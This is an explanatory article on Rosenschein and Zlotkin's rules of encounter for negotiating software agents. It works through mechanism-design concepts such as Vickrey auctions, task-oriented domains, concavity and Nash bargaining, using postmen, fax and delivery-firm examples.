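# Rules of encounter: designing negotiation protocols for autonomous agents

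## What rules of encounter are and what they are meant to achieve

Rules of encounter are the public rules under which software agents make agreements when different people have built them for different ends. The rules settle which deals an agent may propose, the order of offers, and what happens if the agents never agree. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin, who began the work together at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, developed the idea between 1989 and 1996 and named it in their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994). It belongs partly to artificial intelligence and partly to mechanism design, the branch of game theory that looks for rules that will lead self-interested players to a desired outcome.

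The founding scenario is a standards meeting imagined by Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*. Representatives of several companies meet to agree on how their products will negotiate with each other. The products could be pocket organizers that schedule meetings for their owners, or computers that balance message traffic between telephone networks. The representatives compare procedures with proven properties. One always finds the arrangement with the greatest total benefit, though a single company's agent may do very badly. Another keeps the agents' gains close together but leaves everyone slightly worse off. Under a third, no company has any reason to build an agent that lies. After debating the options, the representatives choose one procedure, and the companies then build their agents.

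A committee of engineers from different companies can agree on the rules, but each company then writes its own agent in private, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein thought that any attempt to dictate the agent's internal design would probably fail. If the rules reward a devious agent, some company has a reason to build one. So the committee has to consider how its engineers will design agents under each set of rules when each is trying to get the best results for one firm. Rosenschein and Zlotkin wanted to tell the committee what each choice of rules would lead to. They left the choice itself to the committee, since one firm may care most about quick agreement and another about protection from manipulation.

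### Agents, protocols and strategies

An *agent*, here, is a program that acts for somebody, and that somebody (a person or an organization) is its *principal*. An *encounter* is one occasion on which agents with given goals meet and may negotiate. The *protocol* is the public part: the permitted deals, the order of moves, and whatever ends the process. A *strategy* is the way one agent chooses its moves within the protocol, and it stays in its designer's hands. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare the protocol to the rules for moving the pieces in chess, and the strategy to the way a player decides on the next move. A protocol together with the strategy that its authors recommend for it is a *mechanism*. (Network engineers use "protocol" for the format of messages. The rules of encounter sit a level above that, and take it for granted that the agents can already exchange messages and understand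 them.)

Game theorists use "strategy" to mean a complete plan, fixed before play begins, for every situation that might come up. A computer program is such a plan, while few human negotiators have one, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein took this as a reason to think that game theory fits machines better than the people it was invented to describe. They added that a program can have consistent preferences, no moods, and an explicit number for how good an outcome is. They granted that no program has the unlimited reasoning power that game theorists often assume. The argument is a good one for the hand-written programs of the 1990s, but it depends on someone having written down the agent's preferences.

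That explicit number is the agent's *utility*, which measures what the agent gains from a deal. If a delivery robot would have to travel five miles to finish its own round, and swapping parcels cuts the trip to three, its utility from the deal is two. If the talks fail, the result is the *conflict deal*, which is whatever happens by default. In this example, each robot does its own round and gains nothing.

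A deal is *Pareto optimal* if no other deal would be better for one agent without being worse for another. Suppose two agents can choose among three deals, which give them utilities of 4 and 4, 5 and 5, or 9 and 2. The 4-and-4 deal is not Pareto optimal, because both agents prefer 5 and 5. The other two deals are Pareto optimal, because switching from one to the other always makes one agent worse off. A committee can therefore use the test to rule out wasteful deals, but not to decide who should get what.

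An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Zlotkin and Rosenschein list several kinds in order of strength in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, their other paper of October 1996. In a Nash equilibrium, the weakest kind, each strategy is a best reply to the strategies the other agents are using. A perfect equilibrium must also hold at every later stage of the game, so that an agent never reaches a point where it would do better to abandon its strategy. In a dominant-strategy equilibrium, each agent's strategy is best whatever the others do, so no agent needs to predict what the others will do.

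### One designer or many

Early researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, the study of systems in which several programs solve problems together, mostly did not need rules of encounter. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) observed in *Deals Among Rational Agents* that virtually all of their colleagues assumed that agents had identical or non-conflicting goals. They called this the benevolent agent assumption and dropped it. In one of their examples, an automated secretary arranging a meeting with another should represent its own owner's wishes, which will overlap with the other owner's wishes but not be the same.

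When one designer controls every agent, a researcher only has to show that a behavior is good for the system as a whole, because the designer can then impose it. With many designers, no one can impose it on every agent, so whoever writes the rules can only try to make the behavior worth programming for each designer, who considers only their own principal's interests. An observer cannot always tell which kind of system is running, since a single owner may make its agents compete to improve the whole system, and agents from rival firms may share information because it benefits their own firms.

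The *social laws* of Yoav Shoham, Moshe Tennenholtz and Yoram Moses are the best-known middle course between full control and full freedom. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had in mind a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. Having a single programmer for all of them was not an option, and the robots would have been overwhelmed if they had to negotiate every time two of them approached each other. A social law requiring every robot to keep to the right of the path would prevent head-on collisions without any negotiation.

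They worked the idea out on a grid of *n* by *n* cells, such as the aisles of a warehouse, with fewer robots than rows. Under their law, robots that cannot sense each other all follow a single snaking circuit through every cell. No two robots collide, and each reaches any target within a number of steps proportional to *n*². For robots that can see one cell ahead, they devised a law with one-way lanes and first-come priority at junctions, which allows routes close to the best possible. These results hold only if every programmer obeys the law.

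Keeping to the right would probably survive without that condition, since a robot gains little by driving on the left when everybody else is on the right. The snaking circuit seems much less likely to survive. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, a robot whose target lies one cell behind it has to make 399 moves to get there legally. Fewer than one cell in twenty holds another robot, so a programmer might well decide to risk the single step back. This illustrates Zlotkin and Rosenschein's objection that a law can be good for everyone if everyone follows it, and still give each designer a reason to break it. Shoham and Tennenholtz had seen this problem themselves, and they end their paper by asking, without answering, how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents.

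Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, partly addressed the problem that some social laws may be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. He defined a *stable* social law for two agents who each care about the payoff they can guarantee in the worst case. The law forbids some strategies and allows others. It is stable if, when the other agent obeys it, all the allowed strategies guarantee an agent the same payoff and no forbidden strategy guarantees more. Stable laws exist in more encounters than stable conventions, which prescribe exactly one action for each agent. But Tennenholtz also showed that some encounters have no stable law, and that finding one is computationally intractable in general.

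He also criticized the negotiation researchers, noting that most of them took it for granted that agents would carry out a deal once they had made it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, for example, assume that someone outside can enforce a deal after the agents have publicly agreed to it. Researchers who study social laws assume that agents obey throughout, while those who study rules of encounter let agents scheme until they reach a deal and assume obedience only after that.

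### Five criteria

Zlotkin and Rosenschein suggest five attributes for the committee to look for, but say it need not accept all of them or weigh them equally.

*Efficiency* means that an agreement should not squander anything. Their main test is Pareto optimality, and among the deals that pass it they prefer those with a larger total. In the example above, 9 and 2 adds up to more than 5 and 5, but the agent that would get 2 has no reason to sacrifice itself for the sum. (The two papers of October 1996 disagree on a detail here. In one, the authors write that neither kind of optimality implies the other; in the paper on state-oriented domains, that the largest total implies Pareto optimality. The second statement is correct for any given set of deals: if one agent could gain at nobody's expense, the total could still rise.)

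*Stability* means that no designer has an incentive to switch to a different, manipulative strategy. It matters most in open systems, where new agents keep arriving with goals and tricks that the original designers never discussed. *Simplicity* means that negotiating takes little computing and few messages. *Distribution* means that there is no central decision maker, which could become a bottleneck or bring the whole system down if it failed. In the papers, *symmetry* means either that no agent has to play a special role or that the rules ignore irrelevant differences, such as who manufactured an agent. Under the second meaning, the rules may still treat an agent with many tasks differently from one with few.

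Some of these goals support each other. Stability makes a protocol simpler to use, because nobody needs to spend effort outguessing opponents if the published strategy is the best one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also insist that efficiency is worth little without stability, since designers will abandon an efficient strategy whenever a selfish one gets better results.

Efficiency and stability can conflict, even with only two agents. Suppose two agents share a goal that would cost either of them 10 to reach alone. The goal is worth only 8 to each, and each keeps that figure private. Together they could reach it for 12, with one role that costs 9, another that costs 3, and a weighted coin to decide who takes which. Before they bargain, each declares what the goal is worth to it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare two rules for such cases, assuming that no agent ever overstates the goal's worth. Under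 the strict rule, there is no deal if both declarations are below the cost of acting alone. The agents here therefore miss a joint gain of 4, which makes the rule inefficient, but it is stable because neither agent can do better by changing its declaration.

Under a tolerant rule the two may bargain anyway. If both declare 8, they split the gain, and each bears an expected cost of 6 and comes out 2 ahead. But an agent that declares 4 while the other honestly declares 8 bears only 4 and comes out 4 ahead. If both try this, their declarations add up to 8, which does not cover a plan that costs 12, so there is no deal. It is unclear how much this would matter in practice. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that an agent needs to know the other's true worth to be sure that it will benefit from the lie, and it usually will not know this.

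Stability can also require waste. Rosenschein worked with Eithan Ephrati on the Clarke tax, a voting procedure that makes agents pay for the effect of their votes. The procedure is stable only if the payments leave the system, so the agents as a group lose whatever they pay.

### Bids for a telephone call

Rosenschein and Zlotkin liked to explain their approach with a telephone example. In the United States of the early 1990s, customers signed up with one long-distance company and dialed extra digits to use another. In the example, a chip in the handset instead collects bids from all the carriers each time the customer dials, and gives the call to the lowest bidder. The carriers' computers simultaneously bid a price per minute, in a split second. Suppose the lowest prices that would give each carrier an acceptable profit are 18 cents for MCI, 20 for AT&T and 23 for Sprint.

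Under the obvious rule, which pays the winner what it bid, a carrier has a reason to bid above its true figure. If all three bid their true figures, MCI gets the call at 18 cents. But MCI's programmers may guess that no rival will go below 22 cents, and bid 21. If they are right, MCI earns three extra cents a minute. With the figures above, however, AT&T wins at 20, and the call does not go to the cheapest carrier. The wasted effort may matter more than the occasional misplaced call, because each company now has a motive to model its rivals' bidding, find out which of their switching stations are down, and pay people to do this instead of cutting the cost of calls. The procedure is distributed and symmetric, but it fails on the other three criteria.

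Suppose instead that the lowest bidder still wins but is paid the *second-lowest* bid. Economists call this a Vickrey auction, after William Vickrey. If MCI bids its minimum of 18 cents a minute and the next-lowest bid is 20, MCI gets 20. It cannot do better with another bid. At 19 it would still win and get 20, and at 21 it would lose a call on which it could have made two cents a minute. If it bid 15 and a rival bid 16, it would win but carry the call for 16, two cents less than its minimum.

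The same reasoning works for any numbers. If a carrier's true minimum is *c* and the lowest bid among its rivals is *r*, the carrier gains *r* − *c* by winning, whatever it bid. Its bid affects only whether it wins. It wants to win exactly when *r* is greater than *c*, and bidding *c* makes it win in exactly those cases. Truthful bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, the strongest kind of equilibrium. The second-price rule is also *incentive compatible*, which means that truth-telling is an agent's best reply when the others tell the truth. The rule meets all five criteria, and carriers can use the money they would have spent on espionage to lower the price of calls.

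The caller pays 20 cents a minute, although the cheapest carrier, MCI, would have accepted 18. Rosenschein and Zlotkin called the difference a small premium that shrinks as more carriers join. That seems too hard on their own rule, because the caller would pay 18 cents under pay-what-you-bid only if MCI bid honestly, and their objection to pay-what-you-bid was that MCI would not. Teytelboym (2021), in *Discovering Auctions*, gives the general result that all the common auction formats bring in the same revenue when bidders' values are private and independent and some other standard assumptions hold.

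For example, suppose three carriers have independent costs, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 30 cents. The lowest cost then averages 15 cents and the second-lowest 20, so the caller pays an average of 20 cents under the second-price rule. Under pay-what-you-bid, in equilibrium each carrier bids its cost plus a third of the difference between that cost and 30 cents, so a carrier with a cost of 18 cents bids 22. Since the lowest cost averages 15 cents, the winning bid averages 20, and the caller pays no premium on average under the second-price rule.

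Real carriers' costs may not be independent, since a storm that knocks out lines could raise them all at once. Milgrom (2024) counts this revenue result among several celebrated ones that rest on "deeply unrealistic assumptions", including the independence of bidders' values. Without independence, the caller might pay somewhat more under one rule than the other, and the example doesn't show which. The argument for truthful bidding is stronger because it needs no assumption about how the rivals' costs are related.

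### How the work developed

In Rosenschein and Genesereth's 1985 paper, agents make binding deals. Each agent names the set of joint actions whose results it would accept. A joint action that appears in every agent's set becomes the deal, and if there are several, a fair arbiter picks one. The agents must then carry it out. Rosenschein and Genesereth were studying which moves and offers are rational for an agent in a given game. Rosenschein turned to designing the game itself later, in his work with Zlotkin.

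In *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University*, Rosenschein lists the steps in this research. He claims that the group was the first in artificial intelligence to use game theory to analyze interactions among agents, and that it introduced mechanism design into the field. A 1989 conference paper dealt with agents that share out tasks, and introduced the example of two postmen who can swap letters before they set off. A 1990 paper covered agents whose goals conflict, and a 1991 paper covered agents that deceive each other about what they have to do. By then the two researchers had results for particular settings, but no explanation for why a rule that worked for the postmen failed elsewhere. Their 1993 paper on a "domain theory" began to provide one, and the book followed in 1994. Three journal articles came out in 1996. The two from October contain the fullest statement of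 the theory, one for agents that exchange tasks and one for agents whose actions can interfere with each other.

### Domain, protocol, strategy

The telephone call is an unusually easy case because there is only one thing to allocate and there is money to pay for it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein mostly do without money in their own designs, and let agents compensate each other by taking on work or tossing a weighted coin. They build a mechanism in a fixed order, which they illustrate with a carpool in which you have three children to take to school each morning and your neighbor has four.

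The designers begin by agreeing on the domain, which means stating what counts as a goal (each child at the right school), what an agent can do, and what each action costs. The guarantees depend on this definition, because a rule that makes lying pointless in one domain may reward it in another. *Rules of Encounter* sorts domains by whether agents have separate tasks to do, want the world in certain states, or can rate states as better and worse.

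The protocol has two parts. The first is the space of possible deals, which determines, for example, whether the parents may agree to toss a coin each morning or consider a plan that sends both cars to the same school. The second is the process for choosing one of those deals. Each parent might propose a schedule in turn, which the other could accept or counter, or the rules might let either parent make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal at any point. Much of the theory covers any process that ends at the deal with the largest product of utilities, a solution that comes from John Nash's work on bargaining.

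The strategy comes last, and the committee can only recommend one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe this as a service to the designers, who get a way to play and a proof that their agents cannot do better with another. Because all the designers hear the same recommendation, Zlotkin and Rosenschein require only a Nash equilibrium, in which no company's agent gains by playing differently while the others' agents follow the recommended strategy. They do not insist on dominant strategies like those in the telephone auction. They also let a protocol have several equilibria, some of them wasteful, as long as the designers can pick out a good one together, whereas they say classical mechanism design requires the equilibrium to be unique.

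## Describing the domain before choosing the rules

Suppose two agents pool all their jobs and toss a weighted coin to decide which of them does everything. If the jobs are faxes to send, neither agent can gain by lying about its list. If they are letters to deliver on foot, an agent can sometimes gain by claiming an extra letter, which it could write if asked to show it. The results differ because a fax to Rome costs the same whatever else is on the list, while one more letter may add no distance to one round and require a detour on another. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1993), in *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation*, used such differences to work out which procedures are safe from lying in which settings.

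This is why the committee starts by describing the domain. The description has to be precise enough to test, and most of the tests concern the cost of doing several jobs together.

### Three nested classes

In a *task-oriented domain*, each agent has a list of jobs that it could do alone, with all the resources it needs and no interference from other agents. The carpool is an example, since parents who fail to agree are no worse off than if they had no neighbor to share the driving with.

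In a *state-oriented domain*, agents want the world to be in a certain state, and their actions have side effects on each other. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of a married couple with one car. Either could drive to work if they were alone, but when one takes the car, the other has to find another way. Side effects can also help. At the weekend the husband wants the garage empty to do some carpentry, and his wife empties it by driving to a baseball game, without any agreement between them. Postmen never help each other by accident like this, because a letter reaches its address only if its owner delivers it or hands it to someone who will.

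An agent in a state-oriented domain either reaches its goal or does not. In a *worth-oriented domain*, it can also rate the states in between. The standard example is the Tileworld, a grid on which agents push tiles into holes worth different amounts to each of them. An agent would like all its holes filled but can settle for some of them, which gives the agents more room to compromise.

Each class contains the one before it. A list of letters to deliver also describes a desired state, in which every letter is in its mailbox. A goal that an agent either reaches or misses is a rating with only two grades. Guarantees for a narrower class do not necessarily hold for a broader one, so a procedure that is efficient and stable for postmen may be neither for the couple with the car. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also say that the hierarchy is incomplete. For example, they exclude pure spite, because an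 agent that wants its opponent to fail, whatever the opponent wants, has no fixed set of target states.

It helps to classify a new domain by asking what would happen if the agents never communicated. If each would finish its own work, with effort that does not depend on the others, the domain is task-oriented. If one agent could block, delay or accidentally help another, the domain is at least state-oriented. If a half-finished job also has some value, the domain is worth-oriented.

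The answers can change with small details, as they do for AI agents that look things up in a shared database. Two agents that only read records normally don't interfere with each other, but on an overloaded server one agent's reading would slow down the other's. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) point out that a single agent could in theory send hundreds or thousands of requests a second. They also describe an agent that looks for a new crew for a delayed flight by trying out transactions, each with dozens of updates. If two such agents saved their changes to the same roster, each could undo the other's work. They propose letting agents say how accurate an answer has to be, so that an agent comparing sales on two coasts might accept figures for two states on each coast. An agent has graded goals if it places some value on a rough answer and more on an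 exact one.

### Tasks, agents and a cost function

Formally, a task-oriented domain has three components, ⟨*T*, *A*, *c*⟩. *T* is the set of all possible tasks, *A* is the list of agents, and *c* is a cost function. For every finite set of tasks *X*, *c*(*X*) is what a single agent would have to spend to do all of them. The cost function must meet two conditions:

- *c*(∅) = 0, so an agent with nothing to do pays nothing.
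- If *X* ⊆ *Y*, then *c*(*X*) ≤ *c*(*Y*), so extra tasks never make the total cheaper. Mathematicians call this property *monotonic*.

An encounter is then a list of task sets, one for each agent.

The definition requires the cost of a set of tasks to be the same whichever agent does them, and the other agents' tasks must not affect it. Tasks are indivisible. A quantity discount that made ten parcels cheaper to send than nine would violate monotonicity. In the standard examples, the agents can also exchange tasks for free before they start.

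Zlotkin and Rosenschein work mainly with four such domains:

| Domain | A task | Cost of a set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Postmen | Take letters to an address | Length of the shortest round trip from the post office through all the addresses |
| Delivery | Take containers to a warehouse | Length of the shortest trip from the distribution point through all the warehouses, with no return |
| Database | Answer a query | Smallest number of database operations that produces all the answers |
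| Fax | Send faxes to a number | Sum of the connection charges |

Postmen can carry any number of letters, and an agent that has paid for a connection can send any number of faxes through it. In the database domain, one agent might want the records of female employees who earn over $50,000, and another might want the records of female employees with more than three children. Both need the list of female employees, so one can extract it and share it.

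This sort of overlap is common today. Liu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, make 50 attempts at each problem in BIRD, a benchmark of questions to translate into database queries. When they broke the queries down into steps, the distinct steps often made up less than 10 to 20 percent of the total, so a system that shared results could have skipped most of the work. The queries of two unrelated companies presumably overlap far less than 50 attempts at one question by one model, so sharing would save less work between companies. *Efficient LLM Serving for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes the same redundancy in agents' requests to language models.

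### How costs combine

A domain is *subadditive* if putting two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately:

*c*(*X* ∪ *Y*) ≤ *c*(*X*) + *c*(*Y*)

The postmen domain is subadditive because an agent with both sets of letters can always walk one round, return to the post office, and walk the other, and it may find a shorter route. The delivery domain is almost identical, but its agents don't have to return to base, and it is not subadditive. Suppose one warehouse is a mile to the left of the distribution point and another is a mile to the right. Each delivery alone takes 1 mile, but the two together take 3, because the agent has to come back past the distribution point to reach the other side. Postmen on the same road would walk 2 miles for each delivery alone and 4 for both, which satisfies the formula. Subadditivity can therefore depend on whether agents must return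 to base at the end of the day, which is easy to leave out of a specification. The main results on bargaining and honesty in the 1996 paper assume a subadditive domain.

A single encounter that violates subadditivity is enough to show that a domain is not subadditive. To show that a domain is subadditive, the designers need an argument that covers every possible set of tasks, like the one about walking two rounds, because checking even a thousand encounters could miss a violation. The same goes for the stricter classes.

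A domain is *concave* if a batch of extra tasks never costs more to add to a long list than to a shorter list contained in it. For all *X* ⊆ *Y* and any *Z*:

*c*(*Y* ∪ *Z*) − *c*(*Y*) ≤ *c*(*X* ∪ *Z*) − *c*(*X*)

This does not hold for postmen, though it sounds like it should hold for any sensible kind of work. Suppose seven street corners, *a* to *g*, form a loop, each one unit from the next, with the post office at *a*. An eighth corner, *h*, lies on a shortcut between *a* and *d*, one unit from each. An agent with letters for *d*, *e*, *f* and *g* walks 6 units, going around one side of the loop as far as *d* and then home through *h*. It already passes *h*, so a letter for *h* adds 0. If the agent also has letters for *b* and *c*, its best route is the whole loop, which is 7 units and does not pass *h*. A letter for *h* now adds a detour of 2, for a total of 9, so the same stop adds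 more distance to the longer list than to the shorter one.

The same thing can happen in a domain without streets. In another of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, agents put pegs in holes and take them out, and picking up a peg or putting one down costs 1. Hole 1 is empty, and holes 2 and 3 are full. Filling hole 1 costs an agent 2. If the agent also has to empty hole 3, the total is still 2, because it can move that peg into hole 1. But if the agent already had to empty hole 2 as well as fill hole 1, it would move the peg from hole 2 into hole 1, and emptying hole 3 would cost another 2.

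Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that any street map without loops makes the postmen domain concave. On such a map, a new address adds twice its distance from the streets that the agent already walks, and extending the round never increases that distance. Economists who study how to split the cost of a tour call this property *submodular* rather than concave. Herer and Penn (1995), in *Characterizations of naturally submodular graphs*, worked out exactly which maps have it and found an algorithm that recognizes them quickly. Platz (2017), in *On the submodularity of multi-depot traveling salesman games*, restates their condition in terms of how many corners one must close to cut two others off from each other. In effect, a map has the property for all street lengths and any location of the post office unless two of its corners have three separate routes between them, each of which passes through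 some other corner. A single ring road therefore qualifies, but four city blocks in a square do not, because the midpoints of two opposite sides have a route to the left, one to the right and one through the center. In the example with the shortcut, the corners with three routes between them are *a* and *d*.

Designers with a short list of addresses could also check by computer. Platz's version of the formula adds one stop at a time, which is enough, since an agent can add any batch one stop after another. Ten possible addresses require about 190,000 comparisons.

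A domain is *modular* if only the overlap between two sets matters:

*c*(*X* ∪ *Y*) = *c*(*X*) + *c*(*Y*) − *c*(*X* ∩ *Y*)

The fax domain is modular. Suppose a connection costs 3 to Paris, 2 to London and 4 to Rome. One agent has faxes for Paris and London, which cost 5, and the other has faxes for London and Rome, which cost 6. Together the three connections cost 9, which is 5 + 6 minus the 2 for London, since both agents have faxes to send there. The postmen domain is also modular if the streets run out from the post office like the spokes of a wheel, with one address on each, because every delivery is then a separate trip out and back.

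Every modular domain is concave, and every concave domain is subadditive. This is easiest to see from an equivalent definition of concavity that Bilmes (2014) gives in a tutorial on submodular functions. In the notation used here, it is:

*c*(*X* ∪ *Y*) ≤ *c*(*X*) + *c*(*Y*) − *c*(*X* ∩ *Y*)

If the two sides are always equal, the domain is modular. The last term subtracts a cost, which is never negative, so the left side is at most *c*(*X*) + *c*(*Y*), which makes the domain subadditive.

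### Two mistaken classifications

Zlotkin and Rosenschein say that the postmen domain is also modular if a street of the same length joins every pair of corners, but this fails when two agents both have letters and have no address in common. They argue that with streets of length 1, the shortest round through a set of addresses *X* has length |*X*| + 1, where |*X*| is the number of addresses, because the agent walks one street to reach each address and one to get home. This formula gives a length of 1 for an agent with no letters, while their own definition requires 0. If two agents have one letter each, to different corners, each agent's round has length 2. A single round through both corners has length 3, but the modular formula gives 2 + 2 − 0 = 4.

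The formula is correct when the two sets share at least one address, so the mistake is easy to miss. The domain is still concave, because the first stop adds 2 to the route's length and every later stop adds 1. But Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove more about honesty in modular domains than in concave ones, so a committee that trusted the label "modular" would be relying on theorems whose proofs do not cover its case. The streets also have to be equal in length. Adding very long roads to the map with the shortcut could connect every remaining pair of corners directly, but no agent would use the new roads, so the domain would be no more concave than before.

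The database domain has a more serious problem. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call it concave without proof, but it is not concave if each operation applies one condition to a set of records or combines two sets. Suppose an agent wants the list of women who earn over $50,000. It can select the women and then the high earners among them, which takes two operations. Also requesting the list of all women adds no operations, because the agent has already produced that list. Suppose instead that the agent wants both the list of women who earn over $50,000 and the list of everyone who does. Two operations are still enough if it selects the high earners first and then the women among them. But the agent no longer produces the list of all women along the way, so requesting that list adds one operation. The same request adds more operations to the larger set of requests than to the smaller one, which cannot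 happen in a concave domain.

The domain may not be concave when agents can choose the order of operations. If each query had a fixed list of operations, the cost of a set of queries would be the number of different operations on their lists. Adding a query to a larger set would then never require more new operations than adding it to a smaller set contained in it, so the domain would be concave. Real database software chooses the order, and the best choice for one query depends on which other queries it has to answer. *Efficient and Provable Multi-Query Optimization* (Kathuria and Sudarshan, 2015) gives an example from earlier work in which two queries each combine three tables, two of which appear in both queries. The total cost is 460 units if the software plans each query separately, and 370 if it changes one of the plans so that both queries can use the same intermediate result.

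Kathuria and Sudarshan also note that an exhaustive search for the best combined plan must consider on the order of *n*ⁿ possibilities for a problem of size *n*. The theory assumes that agents know *c*(*X*), but for large sets of queries they may have to estimate it, and two companies' agents may do so differently.

### Two delivery firms

Researchers have proposed that rival freight carriers share deliveries so that their trucks travel fuller. *Fair collaborative vehicle routing* (2023) cites earlier findings that this can cut costs by around 4 to 46 percent. In a simple version, two parcel firms' vans leave the same depot every morning with room to spare and return at night. Each firm has a software agent with a list of addresses, and the agents can swap parcels before the vans leave.

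Each firm could deliver its own parcels alone, at a cost that does not depend on the other, so the domain is task-oriented. It is the postmen domain with vans, and it is subadditive because the vans return. An ordinary city has many blocks, so the committee can't assume the domain is concave and should expect that a firm will sometimes gain by inventing a delivery. The domain would be concave if the same two firms worked in a valley with one main road and a few dead-end side roads.

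Several ordinary business decisions would change this. If drivers took their vans home after the last stop, the firms would be in the delivery domain, which is not even subadditive. Using small vans would make the domain non-concave, even on the simplest roads. Suppose a van holds five parcels and all the addresses are in one building, a mile from the depot. A fifth parcel adds no distance to a load of four, but a sixth requires another trip of two miles. The domain is still subadditive, since a firm can always deliver two sets of parcels separately.

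A second depot can have the same effect. Platz describes a straight road with a depot at each end and three stops between them, all one unit apart, where vans can set out from either depot. Serving the middle stop costs 4, and a van from the right-hand depot can also serve the right-hand stop at no extra cost. But if the left-hand stop is already on the list, the lowest-cost plan serves the left-hand and middle stops from the left-hand depot, and adding the right-hand stop raises the cost by 2. If each firm could use only its own depot, the case would not fit the definition, because the same parcels would cost the two firms different amounts.

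Contracts can also make the costs unequal. *Collaborative electric vehicle routing with meet points* (2023) distinguishes requests that a carrier is willing to share from those it has to serve itself, for example because of a contract. If only one of the firms has to visit the airport every day, delivering a parcel to a hotel next to the airport adds almost nothing to that firm's costs but requires a long drive from the other. The committee would then need a separate cost function for each firm and would have to check which of the theorems still hold.

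None of these changes lets one firm get in the other's way. A loading bay with room for only one van would, because the first van to arrive would make the other wait. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe a case like this as state-oriented. Three agents need a shared resource for two, three and two units of time, and only two can use it at once. In the schedule they show, the third agent waits two units, at a cost of 1 each. Shared warehouses that can fill up would also let the parcel firms get in each other's way. If customers also accepted late parcels for a reduced fee, an agent could compare a partly finished round with a complete one, and the domain would be worth-oriented.

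The negotiation itself could have a less visible side effect. *Collaborative electric vehicle routing with meet points* reports that carriers often resist giving all their customers' data to a central planner. A firm that shows a rival its customers' addresses may later lose some of those customers, even if the two never reach a deal. The cost function counts only miles driven, so the committee would have to add this loss to its description of the domain or limit what the agents reveal.

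## Choosing the permitted deals and the bargaining procedure

Once the committee has described the domain, it can choose the protocol. The options are easiest to compare in the fax domain, where costs add up. Suppose a connection costs 4 to London, 2 to Rome and 3 to Paris. Agent 1 has faxes for London and Rome, which would cost it 6 to send alone. Agent 2 has faxes for London and Paris, which would cost it 7. Together they need three connections, which cost 9, so they can save 4 (the price of a second call to London) if they agree on who calls which city.

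### Pure and mixed deals

A *pure deal* is a fixed division of the tasks between the agents. If only one agent calls each city, there are eight possible divisions. An agent's utility is what it saves compared with sending its own faxes.

| Agent 1 calls | Agent 2 calls | Utility of agent 1 | Utility of agent 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | London, Rome, Paris | 6 | −2 | −12 |
| Rome | London, Paris | 4 | 0 | 0 |
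| Paris | London, Rome | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| London | Rome, Paris | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rome, Paris | London | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| London, Rome | Paris | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| London, Paris | Rome | −1 | 5 | −5 |
| London, Rome, Paris | Nobody | −3 | 7 | −21 |

In the conflict deal, both agents send their own faxes and neither saves anything. A deal is *individually rational* if it leaves no agent worse off than the conflict deal does. This rules out the first row and the last two rows. The remaining five deals are also Pareto optimal, because each shares out the full saving of 4, so one agent can gain only what the other loses.

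The deals that pass both tests form the *negotiation set*. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that this set always has at least one member in a two-agent task-oriented domain, though it may have only one. If agent 1 had faxes only for Rome and agent 2 only for Paris, neither could save anything by cooperating, and the conflict deal would be the only member.

A *mixed deal* divides the tasks into two parts and uses a weighted lottery to decide which agent takes which part. For example, one part is Rome, the other is London and Paris, and agent 1 has a 3/5 chance of getting Rome. Agent 1's expected cost is (3/5 × 2) + (2/5 × 7) = 4, so it saves 2 on average. In an *all-or-nothing deal*, one part contains every task and the other is empty. If agent 1 has a 4/9 chance of making all three calls, its expected cost is 4 and agent 2's is 5, so each again saves 2 on average.

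These lotteries let the agents divide the saving in any proportion, including ones that no pure deal can match. The all-or-nothing deal saves Agent 1 an average of 2, but the agent ends up paying either nothing or 9, which is 3 more than it would have paid alone. A company that dislikes gambling would prefer the pure deal in which its agent calls London and the other calls Rome and Paris, which saves each agent 2 for certain. The agent that loses the toss would be better off walking away, so the all-or-nothing deal is worth little unless someone can enforce it.

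If the same two companies had the same faxes every morning, they could replace the coin with a rota in which agent 1 makes all the calls on four mornings out of nine. The theory doesn't rely on such repetition. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989), which introduced the two postmen, assumes that each negotiation stands alone, unaffected by past or future ones.

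They also point out that two deals with the same expected cost can take different amounts of time. Two postmen who split the letters may finish sooner than one who carries them all. This makes no difference if each can go home when he finishes his own part. But if both have to wait at the post office until the last letter is delivered, even the postman who carries nothing may prefer to share the work, which changes the negotiation set.

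### Why the largest product?

The negotiation set narrows eight deals to five, but the agents disagree completely about which of the five to choose. Zlotkin and Rosenschein take their answer from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Nash asked how much two highly rational people, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, should each expect to gain from a chance to bargain. Zlotkin and Rosenschein restate his assumptions as five conditions for a fair solution:

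- The deal is individually rational.
- The deal is Pareto optimal.
- If the agents are in symmetric positions, they get the same utility.
- The units don't matter. Multiplying one agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the chosen deal.
- Removing deals that the agents would not have chosen anyway doesn't change the chosen deal. Economists call this *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

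Nash proved that the only rule that meets all of these conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two agents' utilities, measured from the conflict deal. Roth (1977) showed in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that the first condition can replace the second without changing the result.

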